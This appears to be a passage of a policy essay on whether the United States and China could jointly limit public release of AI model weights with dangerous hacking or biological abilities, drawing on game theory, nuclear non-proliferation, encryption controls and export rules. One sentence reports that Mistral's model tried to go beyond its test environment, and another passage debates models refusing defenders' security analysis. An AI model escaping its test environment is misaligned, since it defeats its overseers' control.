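The harm may instead be complete after the first release, if one published model already gives criminals all the help they can use. A second release then adds no harm but still benefits the state that allows it. If the benefit b is less than the harm h, neither state wants to publish first, but once one has published, the other gains by doing the same. It is therefore stable for both states to abstain, and also for both to publish. Assurance that the other state will hold back matters more here than penalties.

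The table gives an example of each case, with state A's result first and state B's second. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Outcome | Dilemma: every release adds harm (b = 3, h = 2) | Self-restraint: every release adds harm (b = 1, h = 2) | Assurance: only the first release adds harm (b = 1, h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A publishes | 1, −2 | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |
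| Only B publishes | −2, 1 | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |
| Both publish | −1, −1 | −3, −3 | −1, −1 |

The greater the harm relative to the benefit, the less the two states need to trust each other. A state that publishes gets b − h for certain. If it abstains, its expected payoff is −ph, where p is the probability that its rival publishes. Publishing is therefore better if p exceeds 1 − b/h, which is 50% with the numbers in the table. If the harm were ten times the benefit, a state would abstain unless it thought its rival was more than 90% likely to publish.

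Developers publish new models every few months, so the states face the dilemma repeatedly. A state may keep a promise because it fears that its rival will otherwise start publishing too. With the numbers in the table, a state that breaks the promise gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. It therefore has no reason to break the promise if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Nobody can publish a model in secret, so the rival would also notice a broken promise. But the threat of retaliation is of little use if a single release could cause a catastrophe.

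### Which case fits which danger

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game. Which of these games applies to published models depends on the danger in question.

Rival governments would face an assurance problem over a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen, if one ever exists. No commercial benefit would outweigh the catastrophe a single copy might cause, so each government would mainly want to know that the other's developers were holding back.

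Hacking looks more like the dilemma, because each stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. China also benefits a lot from releasing models openly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that open release encourages innovation at home, lets Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence and gives Beijing some leverage. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), though he warned in the same speech about how fast AI was advancing. The Chinese government already had the power to limit such releases but had not done so, and *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* took this as a sign that officials did not yet think the security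 risks serious enough.

By November, some companies were behaving as the self-restraint case predicts. Chinese developers had reduced their models' offensive abilities or withheld weights, and American companies were restricting access to their best hacking models. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said the hacking ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach the point where someone could do harm. Developers and officials may have decided that offensive hacking ability does their own side more harm than good.

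Governments and companies may also withhold AI models for reasons other than safety. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking abilities as strategic assets. A government that withholds a hacking model to keep an advantage may still let its own intelligence services use it. American developers also earn money by keeping their models closed. Restraint based on these motives could end once it no longer brings an advantage or a profit.

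The game assumes that both states suffer equally, which may be wrong for hacking. The China-linked group Vapor Panda, for example, used DeepSeek's models against American defence firms. Suppose that each release is worth 3 to the state that allows it, but does harm of 4 to the United States and only 1 to China. The United States abstains because its own release would harm it more than it gained. China publishes, gaining 2, and the United States loses 4. If both promised to abstain, China would give up its gain of 2 and the United States would avoid a loss of 4. There is room for a bargain, but Beijing would refuse unless Washington offered more than its own promise to abstain, such as access to chips.

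Another difficulty is deciding whether a second release adds harm. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about this by asking who would otherwise lack the ability. In his model, each group has a constant yearly rate λ of obtaining an equally good model by other means, such as theft or a foreign release. Publishing a model of usefulness q then adds

q e^(−λt)

to the group's expected ability t years later. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, publication is worth about 39% of the model's full usefulness to those attackers and 50% to the defenders. Opportunistic criminals with no other way to get such a model gain nearly all of it. These rates are assumptions, and Commey stresses that nobody has measured the true ones.

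The same release can therefore enable almost no extra harm by spies, who would soon have had an equivalent anyway, but a lot by petty criminals. The added harm also depends on how easy the model is to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, far more than the minimum needed to hold its weights. A smaller model with the same hacking ability would add harm even though K3 is already public, because many more people could run it. The assurance case applies only if the new model is no stronger, cheaper or easier to use than the one already public.

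In the game, states also decide for their developers, whose interests may differ from theirs. Commey points out that a company can gain from publishing a model, for instance by undercutting a competitor's product, while other people are harmed by its misuse. A company that profits from closed access can instead withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Even if two governments agreed on the risks, they might still have to overcome opposition from their own industries.

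### How rivals limited nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now, yet they jointly drew up the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could be official nuclear powers. In exchange, all the others kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to work towards giving up their own arsenals.

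In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. Their problem resembled a prisoner's dilemma. The seller of a reactor kept the profit, but every country shared the danger from the bombs that might result, and a supplier that refused to sell could lose the business to a less careful competitor.

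*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the regime needed both voluntary compliance and coercion by the superpowers. Other scholars see it as either a bargain that most states accepted willingly or a cartel that the superpowers imposed. In the paper's account, most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the superpowers colluded to coerce them, which was feasible only because there were so few such states. Collusion also protected each superpower from the other, which might otherwise have gained influence with a state that its rival was punishing.

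Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers came to this view after new nuclear arsenals disrupted their alliances, as France became more independent of Washington and China broke with Moscow. They tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

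The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees about the motive. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews of Coe and Vaynman's article and three others, he notes that the United States was still sharing some control of nuclear weapons with its European allies in the late 1950s. In his view, it changed this policy mainly because the Soviet Union had become able to strike American territory and the crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown both sides how dangerous this was. The Soviet Union's main worry was a nuclear-armed West Germany.

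If Nuti is right, the superpowers shared a fear of spread but cooperated only once both felt vulnerable. That is discouraging for early agreement on AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent, for example, still treats the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Nuti's account also suggests that a frightening incident might do more than argument to bring about cooperation.

The nuclear regime had failures too. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea signed it and later left. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Defence Secretary Harold Brown said it would set its objection to Pakistan's nuclear programme "aside for the time being". South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. The United States turned to a more modest aim with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, pressing each state to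 conceal its weapons and not test them.

Many states that had accepted the bargain came to resent it. The five official nuclear powers still have their arsenals more than half a century after promising to work towards disarmament, and Indian officials have called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The cooperation behind the older treaty is also weakening. Bell and colleagues (*The Washington Quarterly*, 2023) expect that the United States will have to "pay more" for non-proliferation deals because the conditions behind its past successes are disappearing. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* attributes the decline in cooperation to growing competition among the United States, China and Russia.

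AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its politics. Two rivals lead the field, both would lose if dangerous capabilities spread further, and other countries want the peaceful benefits. A state could also hold a dangerous model without publishing it, much like an undeclared bomb, so it may be worth pressing for restraint even after a capability exists.

But in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers were mostly asking other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would require the two leading powers to restrain their own companies, which are currently the main source of strong models. The nuclear regime was also designed to stop states. Governments can't use diplomacy or trade sanctions against criminals and terrorists in the same way, so they would have to stop these groups from getting a copy of a dangerous model.

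### Why encryption controls collapsed

Encryption is in some ways a closer comparison, because it is also software. For decades governments nearly monopolised the strongest methods. During the Second World War, the US Navy paid about $50,000 (roughly $1 million today) for each codebreaking machine, and even in the 1960s anyone working on codes needed an expensive computer. In the late 1970s American academics published methods that British government mathematicians had already discovered in secret, including RSA, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key.

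RSA was slow on the computers of the time, and few people could use it at home until about 1990. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that brought strong encryption to personal computers. It soon spread abroad, although American law treated such software as a munition. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case.

American companies could generally export encryption only with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try them all in about 13 days, and a thousand such computers can do it in about 18 minutes. As computers became cheaper, the weakened products offered less and less protection. Foreign customers could get stronger encryption elsewhere, and American software companies complained about the lost sales. In 2000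 the United States lifted most of the controls.

AI resembles encryption in ways that should worry supporters of control. Like a model's weights, encryption software was easy to copy and hard to recall, and it reached more people as computing got cheaper. Both technologies also have large commercial uses and committed defenders of open publication.

The main difference is that encryption mostly protects people. Its spread made spying and policing harder, but it also made online banking and private communication possible. In the game, the benefit was probably more than twice the harm, so rivals had no reason to agree on limits. Hacking tools are different. In 2017 hackers published a tool for attacking Microsoft Windows that they had stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had already issued a fix after the NSA warned it, but Russian hackers still used the tool in a campaign that caused more than $10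 billion in damage.

If encryption had mainly helped attackers, governments would have had a much better reason to control it, but cheap computers and the internet would still have undermined the controls. AI's cost is a stronger reason to think it may be easier to control. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers, whereas a few academics could invent RSA. That advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper, and it doesn't help control weights that are already public.

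A very capable AI system might also help the leading state protect its own networks and sabotage other countries' projects, an advantage no government had over independent cryptographers. But using the system this way would be control by force, and other states would have good reason to fear whoever held it.

Supporters of cooperation can take some encouragement from the secret contact that American and Chinese officials kept up after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, when American public opinion had turned sharply against Beijing. It is harder to say whether governments would recognise a dangerous model in time. Encryption took about twenty years to become common, while open models have recently caught up with closed ones in hacking within months.

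### Developers and states outside the deal

A deal between Washington and Beijing would not automatically bind anyone else. The French company Mistral, for example, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model at the end of October 2026. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) presents the model as a way for companies to gain more control over their cybersecurity.

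Mistral Large 4 has strong hacking-related abilities. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that it is among the top five models on an independent index that tests whether models can find and repair flaws in real software. It also solved 93% of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a set of problems from security competitions. These rankings partly reflect whether a model is willing to do the tasks, and Mistral itself notes that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one such test because they refuse to do it.

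Mistral argues that refusals can stop defenders from studying flaws, and that losing access to a model during an attack is itself a danger. Commey reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because commercial models had refused to analyse an attack. They refused because the evidence, which covered more than 17,000 events, contained working attack code. A provider could give verified defenders special access, so this case doesn't show that everyone needs the weights, but Mistral's concern is reasonable.

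Mistral has shown some concern about risk. According to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*, the company said security experts and government authorities would test a less restricted version before publication. It also said its staff had stopped the model when it tried to go beyond its test environment. But its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed American executives' warnings of human extinction as self-serving. He has a commercial interest too, because Mistral sells itself as the European alternative.

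How much such a developer matters again depends on the type of harm. If every release adds more harm, a release by Mistral makes the world more dangerous but doesn't remove the two powers' reason to restrain their own companies. If the first release does all the harm, each power has to consider whether anyone else will publish. Suppose Washington and Beijing trust each other completely, but three other developers each have an independent 20% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, just below the 50% at which abstaining stops being the better choice in the assurance example. A fourth such developer raises the chance to 59%, and both powers would then do better to publish.

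A two-power deal could even make others more tempted to publish strong models. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing them, much of the demand would go to the French company Mistral.

The two powers have some means of putting pressure on Mistral. The company trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the United States could restrict further supplies, though that is a small number of chips. If each one performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a 90-day run on all of them comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is less than a third of the proposed 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for the top tier of models, so an agreement that used that threshold might not cover Mistral's model. Threatening an ally's leading AI company would also harm US interests. Beijing has little influence over Mistral, though the company has offered customers GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese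 company Z.ai, since August.

Governments that depend on open models would need persuading as well. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between dependency and weakness for countries that can't build leading models. If they rely on American or Chinese services, the provider can copy their data, impose worse terms or cut them off. If they avoid those services, they may fall behind economically and militarily. The paper puts AI computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined.

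Open weights make a country less dependent on a foreign developer, but only partly. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government money, is built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen. A country can keep using such a model whatever happens in Beijing, but it still depends on the original developer for better versions. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads China's proposed export controls as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply even if it doesn't intend to now. The draft controls would leave access through websites and other online services unrestricted, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Foreign users would then rely on a service that someone else can withdraw instead of a copy they control.

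In return for restraint, the two powers could guarantee other countries access to strong closed models, as the nuclear treaty guaranteed access to peaceful technology, and give them a part in testing. Commey proposes that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines for emergencies. Such arrangements would meet some of the need for independence, though each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

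Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that an early agreement could work if most states joined willingly and only a few needed pressure. Few countries now have developers that can produce a strong hacking model, which favours negotiating soon. But other states have to believe what the great powers offer them for joining, and those that remember the unfulfilled promise of nuclear disarmament may want more than another promise.

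### The danger of a shared monopoly

Washington and Beijing might also cooperate to keep the most capable models to themselves, which would preserve their lead over everyone else. Critics object to such a deal because two governments that alone controlled the strongest AI systems could dictate terms to other countries and use the systems against their own citizens. A safety agreement might become a cover for this, because outsiders would have no comparable models to help them check whether a restriction was necessary. The companies that kept their licences would also profit from having fewer competitors.

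One reply is that governments already monopolise the most destructive weapons, and most people prefer this to letting any group have them. Governments could also divide authority over a powerful model among many officials, as they do with nuclear weapons, so that no small group could use it alone. This reply is only partly convincing, because a government could use a general AI model every day for surveillance, propaganda and administration, which it cannot do with a nuclear bomb. Abuse would therefore be more tempting and harder to notice. Safeguards inside an authoritarian government would also protect its rulers better than its citizens.

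Abecassis and colleagues would instead have mid-sized countries pool their chips, researchers and data to create a third centre of power. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership wouldn't have to publish its weights, so it could weaken the monopoly without giving criminals a copy. However, it would be expensive, as they project that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. An agreement would also need the consent of one more party.

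The two powers could also agree to hold back only models that materially help with mass harm, leaving everyone free to train and publish the rest. Other countries would then lose much less. This is easier in biology than in hacking, for the same reason that data filtering is. But the same two governments would decide which models to restrict, and Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for broader restrictions as open models improve.

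The objection is therefore strongest against a deal that reserves advanced AI for two states. Such a deal would probably also be the hardest to enforce, because it gives every other country a reason to defect. The objection is much weaker against a narrow limit on publication that other countries help write and that binds American and Chinese developers first.

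## Agreed limits on public release

The United States and China could agree to limit which models their developers may publish, while leaving them free to train strong ones. The two governments could ban publication of any model above a set capability level, or require tests before each major release. They could let developers widen access in steps (tiered release), or make them wait until defenders have prepared. They could also allow publication once a developer has removed particular abilities. The two governments have not negotiated any of these rules, so the table describes how each would most plausibly work.

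| Rule | Who decides | What testers examine | What counts as a breach | How the other state would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability line | Both governments set it, and each applies it to its own developers | Whether the model reaches the line, including after hostile fine-tuning | Publishing a model above the line | It downloads the model and tests it |
| Tests before release | A national testing body, using methods both accept | Dangerous abilities, with no fixed pass mark | Publishing without a test, or with a false report | It asks for the report and repeats the tests after release |
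| Tiered release | The developer proposes a tier and a national body confirms it | Abilities, and how well the safeguards hold | Giving wider access than the tier allows | It can see public access but not private copies |
| Delay for defenders | Both governments set a minimum wait or a list of milestones | Whether defenders have fixed the flaws the model can find | Publishing early | It sees the date but has to trust reports about the defenders |
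| Removal of abilities | Both governments list the abilities | Whether they are gone, and how cheaply training restores them | Publishing a model that has them or easily regains them | It downloads the model and tries to restore them |

### Where each rule is hard to apply

A limit on releasing capable models needs a precise test. Suppose the two governments used the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack exercise, which Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts and the best closed models completed in six or seven. A ban on releasing any model that can complete the exercise would have covered K3, but a ban on models that complete it at least half the time would not. Results also depend on chance, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row and a 4% chance of failing thirty. The governments would therefore have to agree on the number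 of attempts, the tools and the computing budget as well as the task. In biology, they would also have to decide how much of the test to share, because a good test would contain dangerous information.

Compulsory testing is easier to agree on if no result would bar a model's release, and the United States and China both already have organisations that test models. The American standards centre CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models, and a Chinese think tank close to the government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. But under such an agreement, a developer could still publish a model after a worrying result.

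*Beyond the Binary*, a paper by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. It points out that one company can publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta, for example, released an advanced series of open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. The paper proposes tiered release, in which a developer might begin with a supervised service, then give the weights to selected institutions, and publish them only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks.

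The middle tier is the weakest. Licence terms do little to enforce it. Meta's models, for example, were allegedly used for military purposes in China even though the licence forbade it. An institution that holds the weights also has to protect them as securely as the developer does.

A delay can be useful without lasting for ever. Commey gives a formula for whether it works. Selected defenders receive the model at once and need 1/μ years on average to put protection in place. Capable attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere at a yearly rate λ, and the developer publishes after τ years. The chance that a typical defender is ready before either of these happens is

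μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

His baseline values are μ = 2.5, or about five months to deploy, and λ = 0.95. With these values, the chance is 9% for a two-week delay, 60% for six months and 70% for a year. A defender who needs two years on average has a 26% chance even with a one-year delay. These rates are assumptions, but they suggest that the two weeks Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 were far too short for most defenders. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai did warn organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights.

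Developers have chosen very different delays. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 to publish its largest version, while DeepSeek announced and published R1 on the same day. Commey would tie the delay to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. That makes sense within one country, but in an agreement either government could hold up the other's developers by claiming that its own defenders weren't ready. A fixed maximum delay would prevent this, but some releases would then come too early.

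Removing dangerous abilities before release allows the most openness, though it works better for biology than for hacking. The two governments would need to agree on which abilities to remove. That would be easy for the ability to write code that evades antivirus software, but harder for the ability to find software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

### Anyone can test a published model

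Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the data-filtering study *Deep Ignorance*, argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually good place for the two countries to start. Checking a limit on closed models or training runs takes inspectors, special equipment or trust. Researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and check it against an agreed standard, so neither government has to let foreigners into a laboratory.

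Loke and Casper also think the two countries' interests overlap. Both governments promote open models for economic reasons, and a serious incident involving an open model would probably turn the public in both countries against such models. They suggest beginning with a technical working group that meets regularly to compare concerns and practices. It could then draw up shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps red lines for closed ones. They warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

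Limits on public release are easier to verify than almost anything else in AI, but the test comes after the release that the agreement was meant to prevent. Washington would learn from a failed test that a Chinese developer had broken the rules, or Beijing that an American one had, but by then people all over the world would have copies of the model. Detecting a breach is still useful for hacking capabilities, because the injured state can respond before the next, stronger model appears. In biology, the first breach might be enough to cause the most serious harm.

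Testers could check a model earlier, while the developer offers it as a service but has not yet published the weights. Moonshot opened its K3 service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. If an agreement required, say, sixty days between the two, the other state's testers could examine the model as ordinary customers. They could not fine-tune it freely, so they would miss some of what an attacker could do with it. The developer could also publish a different model from the one it had been serving. To guard against that, the developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of the weights on the first day of the service, which anyone could later compare with the published file.

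A clean test result doesn't prove that a dangerous ability is absent. The testers may lack the skill or tools to bring it out, and attackers keep improving their tools. The method also covers only published models, so it would not reveal that a government had passed weights to a friendly hacking group. If a banned model appeared anonymously on a forum, its maker could claim it had been stolen.

### American measures

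American policy has mostly favoured open release. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-source and open-weight models, wider access to computing power and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls. Commey notes that these controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

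In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, on national security grounds, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The legal force of the request is not entirely clear. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government centre, described it on 22 June as a ban on use by foreign entities, and on 6 July listed the withdrawal of an "export control order". The restriction lasted only weeks. Anthropic could cut off foreign users and then let them back in only because the models were closed and it kept the weights.

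In August the White House completed the framework for the voluntary testing scheme in Trump's June executive order. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that developers may submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the framework doesn't restrict open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A source familiar with the discussions said that it relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which China doesn't care about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

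In July, K3 had revived a different idea, banning Chinese models. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) reports that officials cited cybersecurity, while critics said a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies, and that the downloadable weights could make it nearly impossible to enforce. American companies had also come to rely on the models because they were cheap and good. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) quotes Chinese experts who said a ban would expose weaknesses in American AI and would not halt China's progress.

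The administration considered several milder tools. One was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put the developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. Its actual measures by late 2026 were more limited. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and services that use its model, from their systems. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the department's main worry was the transfer of sensitive data to China, which is a separate problem from criminals downloading the weights. China's commerce ministry replied that the order disregarded the two presidents' understandings, and urged Washington to use the new AI dialogue.

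In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the plan would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. The officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In October, the three most used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese.

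These measures concern who may use a model, and none of them stops an American company from publishing one. The United States therefore has no release limit of its own to offer China in exchange for a Chinese limit. It could offer to adopt a limit, but that would mean reversing part of the Action Plan.

### Chinese measures

Beijing allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, though it could have stopped them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives some likely reasons besides influence abroad. Open models help start-ups attract money and talent, and undercut expensive American services. They also suit companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster thinks cyber threats to China itself could end this policy, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely. When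 Xi praised open source in his July speech, his second point was the need for security and control. Webster sees a tension between the two that Beijing has not resolved.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. A ministry spokesperson said that attack technologies could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This concern is very close to the American worry about terrorists and rogue actors.

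The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ban would cover AI technologies for generating malicious code and evading detection, if they meet set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A licence would be required for tools that help find software flaws, and for the weights and other core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. The biomedical part of the list would ban exports of methods for making pathogens more dangerous, but Akin's account of the AI part mentions no similar entry for models that could help with such work.

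The size thresholds are a poor guide to danger. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, and that the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. Only four models exceeded 2 trillion weights, among them K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. None of them were Z.ai's, so its GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8, would fall below both thresholds. The top-ten rule might still cover it, but that rule is vague, since the draft names no ranking body and counts measures as different as safety and number of users. ChinaTalk also expects some developers to aim just below 2 trillion weights. The size limits may cover more models later, because The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports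 that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

The treatment of open release is a larger gap. The draft exempts any AI technology that has already entered the public domain, for example through open-source publication. For technologies that need a licence, the ministry also promises automatic approval in cases involving open source, so a developer would mainly have to register. It remains unclear whether publishing weights for the first time counts as an export. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release. It also says developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

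The current draft comes close to setting a capability line for attack tools, but not for general models. It might require a licence to sell K3's successor privately to one foreign customer, but not to publish it for everyone. This is a sensible way to protect Chinese technology from foreign competitors while keeping the benefits of openness, but it does little to keep a dangerous general model from criminals.

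The bans and licences were still proposals on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them. The public consultation had ended on 15 November. One part, a registration requirement, has been in force since 16 October. Exporters of any listed technology must first register with the ministry, even for transfers already under way. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses that registration is not a licence and serves mainly to give the government information.

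Some developers have restricted their models before rules required it. Alibaba has withheld its newest Qwen weights, and Tencent and Moonshot have cut their models' hacking abilities, possibly to get ahead of regulation. Ding and Anderson add that these recent models have improved defensive abilities. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, and nobody has published a test of how easily fine-tuning restores the abilities that Tencent and Moonshot removed. The other state's testers could run such a test on any of these models with public weights, without waiting for an agreement.

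### Whom does withholding delay?

Opponents of restriction argue that it may hold back the wrong people, because a spy agency can soon find a substitute for a withheld model, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software often can't. Commey built a model in July 2026 to work out when this matters. It scores each release policy by its effect on social welfare,

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I,

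where b is the yearly benefit from ordinary use, including privacy and competition, H is the yearly harm, and ρ is the rate at which the future counts for less. I is a one-time loss, chiefly from the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

The harm H has two parts. One is misuse by opportunistic criminals, who rarely obtain a model unless it is public. The other grows with the gap between skilled attackers and defenders,

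Δ = Δ₀ + q_S X_S − (q_D + ηn) X_D.

Here Δ₀ is the gap before either group has the model. X_S becomes 1 when skilled attackers have the model or an equivalent, and X_D becomes 1 when defenders do. Having it raises the attackers' ability by q_S and the defenders' by q_D. The term ηn is the extra protection from having many independent defenders, where n is the number of defenders the policy reaches and η is the protection each one adds.

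Commey proves that withholding a model gives skilled attackers more time with it than defenders if and only if attackers find a substitute faster. He notes that this does not settle whether to withhold it, since release also helps opportunistic criminals. In a simplified version of his mathematical model, open release can be better than closed access above some speed of substitution, but no such speed exists if opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is large enough.

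His baseline case shows what drives the result. The totals in the table are his, and the other columns follow from his formulas and baseline values. The units are arbitrary, and a higher total is better.

| Policy | Ordinary benefits | Harm from the attacker–defender gap | Opportunistic misuse | Irreversible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | 0.23 | −1.62 | −0.07 | 0 | −1.46 |
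| Open weights with safeguards | 0.97 | −1.03 | −0.67 | −0.38 | −1.11 |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 1.14 | −0.81 | −1.77 | −0.52 | −1.96 |

A fourth policy, in which the developer gives the model to selected defenders and publishes it with safeguards 1.72 years later, does best, with −1.07. Commey warns against reading the 1.72-year delay as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed. He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, delayed release in 31.3%, closed access in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. With a wider range of assumptions, closed access came first in 32.3%.

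This is a serious argument against permanent secrecy, but supporters of limits can accept much of it. In the baseline, open release scores 0.35 higher than the closed service, with its larger ordinary benefits contributing 0.74. On the security terms alone, the closed service scores about 0.4 higher. The same model would favor the closed service if companies could offer most of those benefits through it, if opportunistic misuse were about 60% worse than Commey assumes, or if the irreversible loss were 0.73 instead of 0.38. For an AI model that could help start a pandemic, 0.73 may be far too low.

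An agreement would also change one of the inputs, the time skilled attackers need to find a substitute. They find substitutes partly because foreign developers publish them, and a joint limit would prevent much of that publication, which a national limit can't. But if defenders' access stays as in the baseline, closed access does better than immediate release with safeguards only when attackers need about three years, instead of one, to find a substitute. If an agreement slowed defenders down as well, much of the gain would disappear. Any limit on publication therefore needs a way to give defenders the model, which is probably the most useful lesson of Commey's work.

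### Where the demand goes

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects more broadly in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restriction without a supervised alternative moves risky activity out of sight. He argues that people turn to informal channels, rely more on foreign cloud companies or choose providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. As evidence, he cites chip controls, which a network evaded by smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

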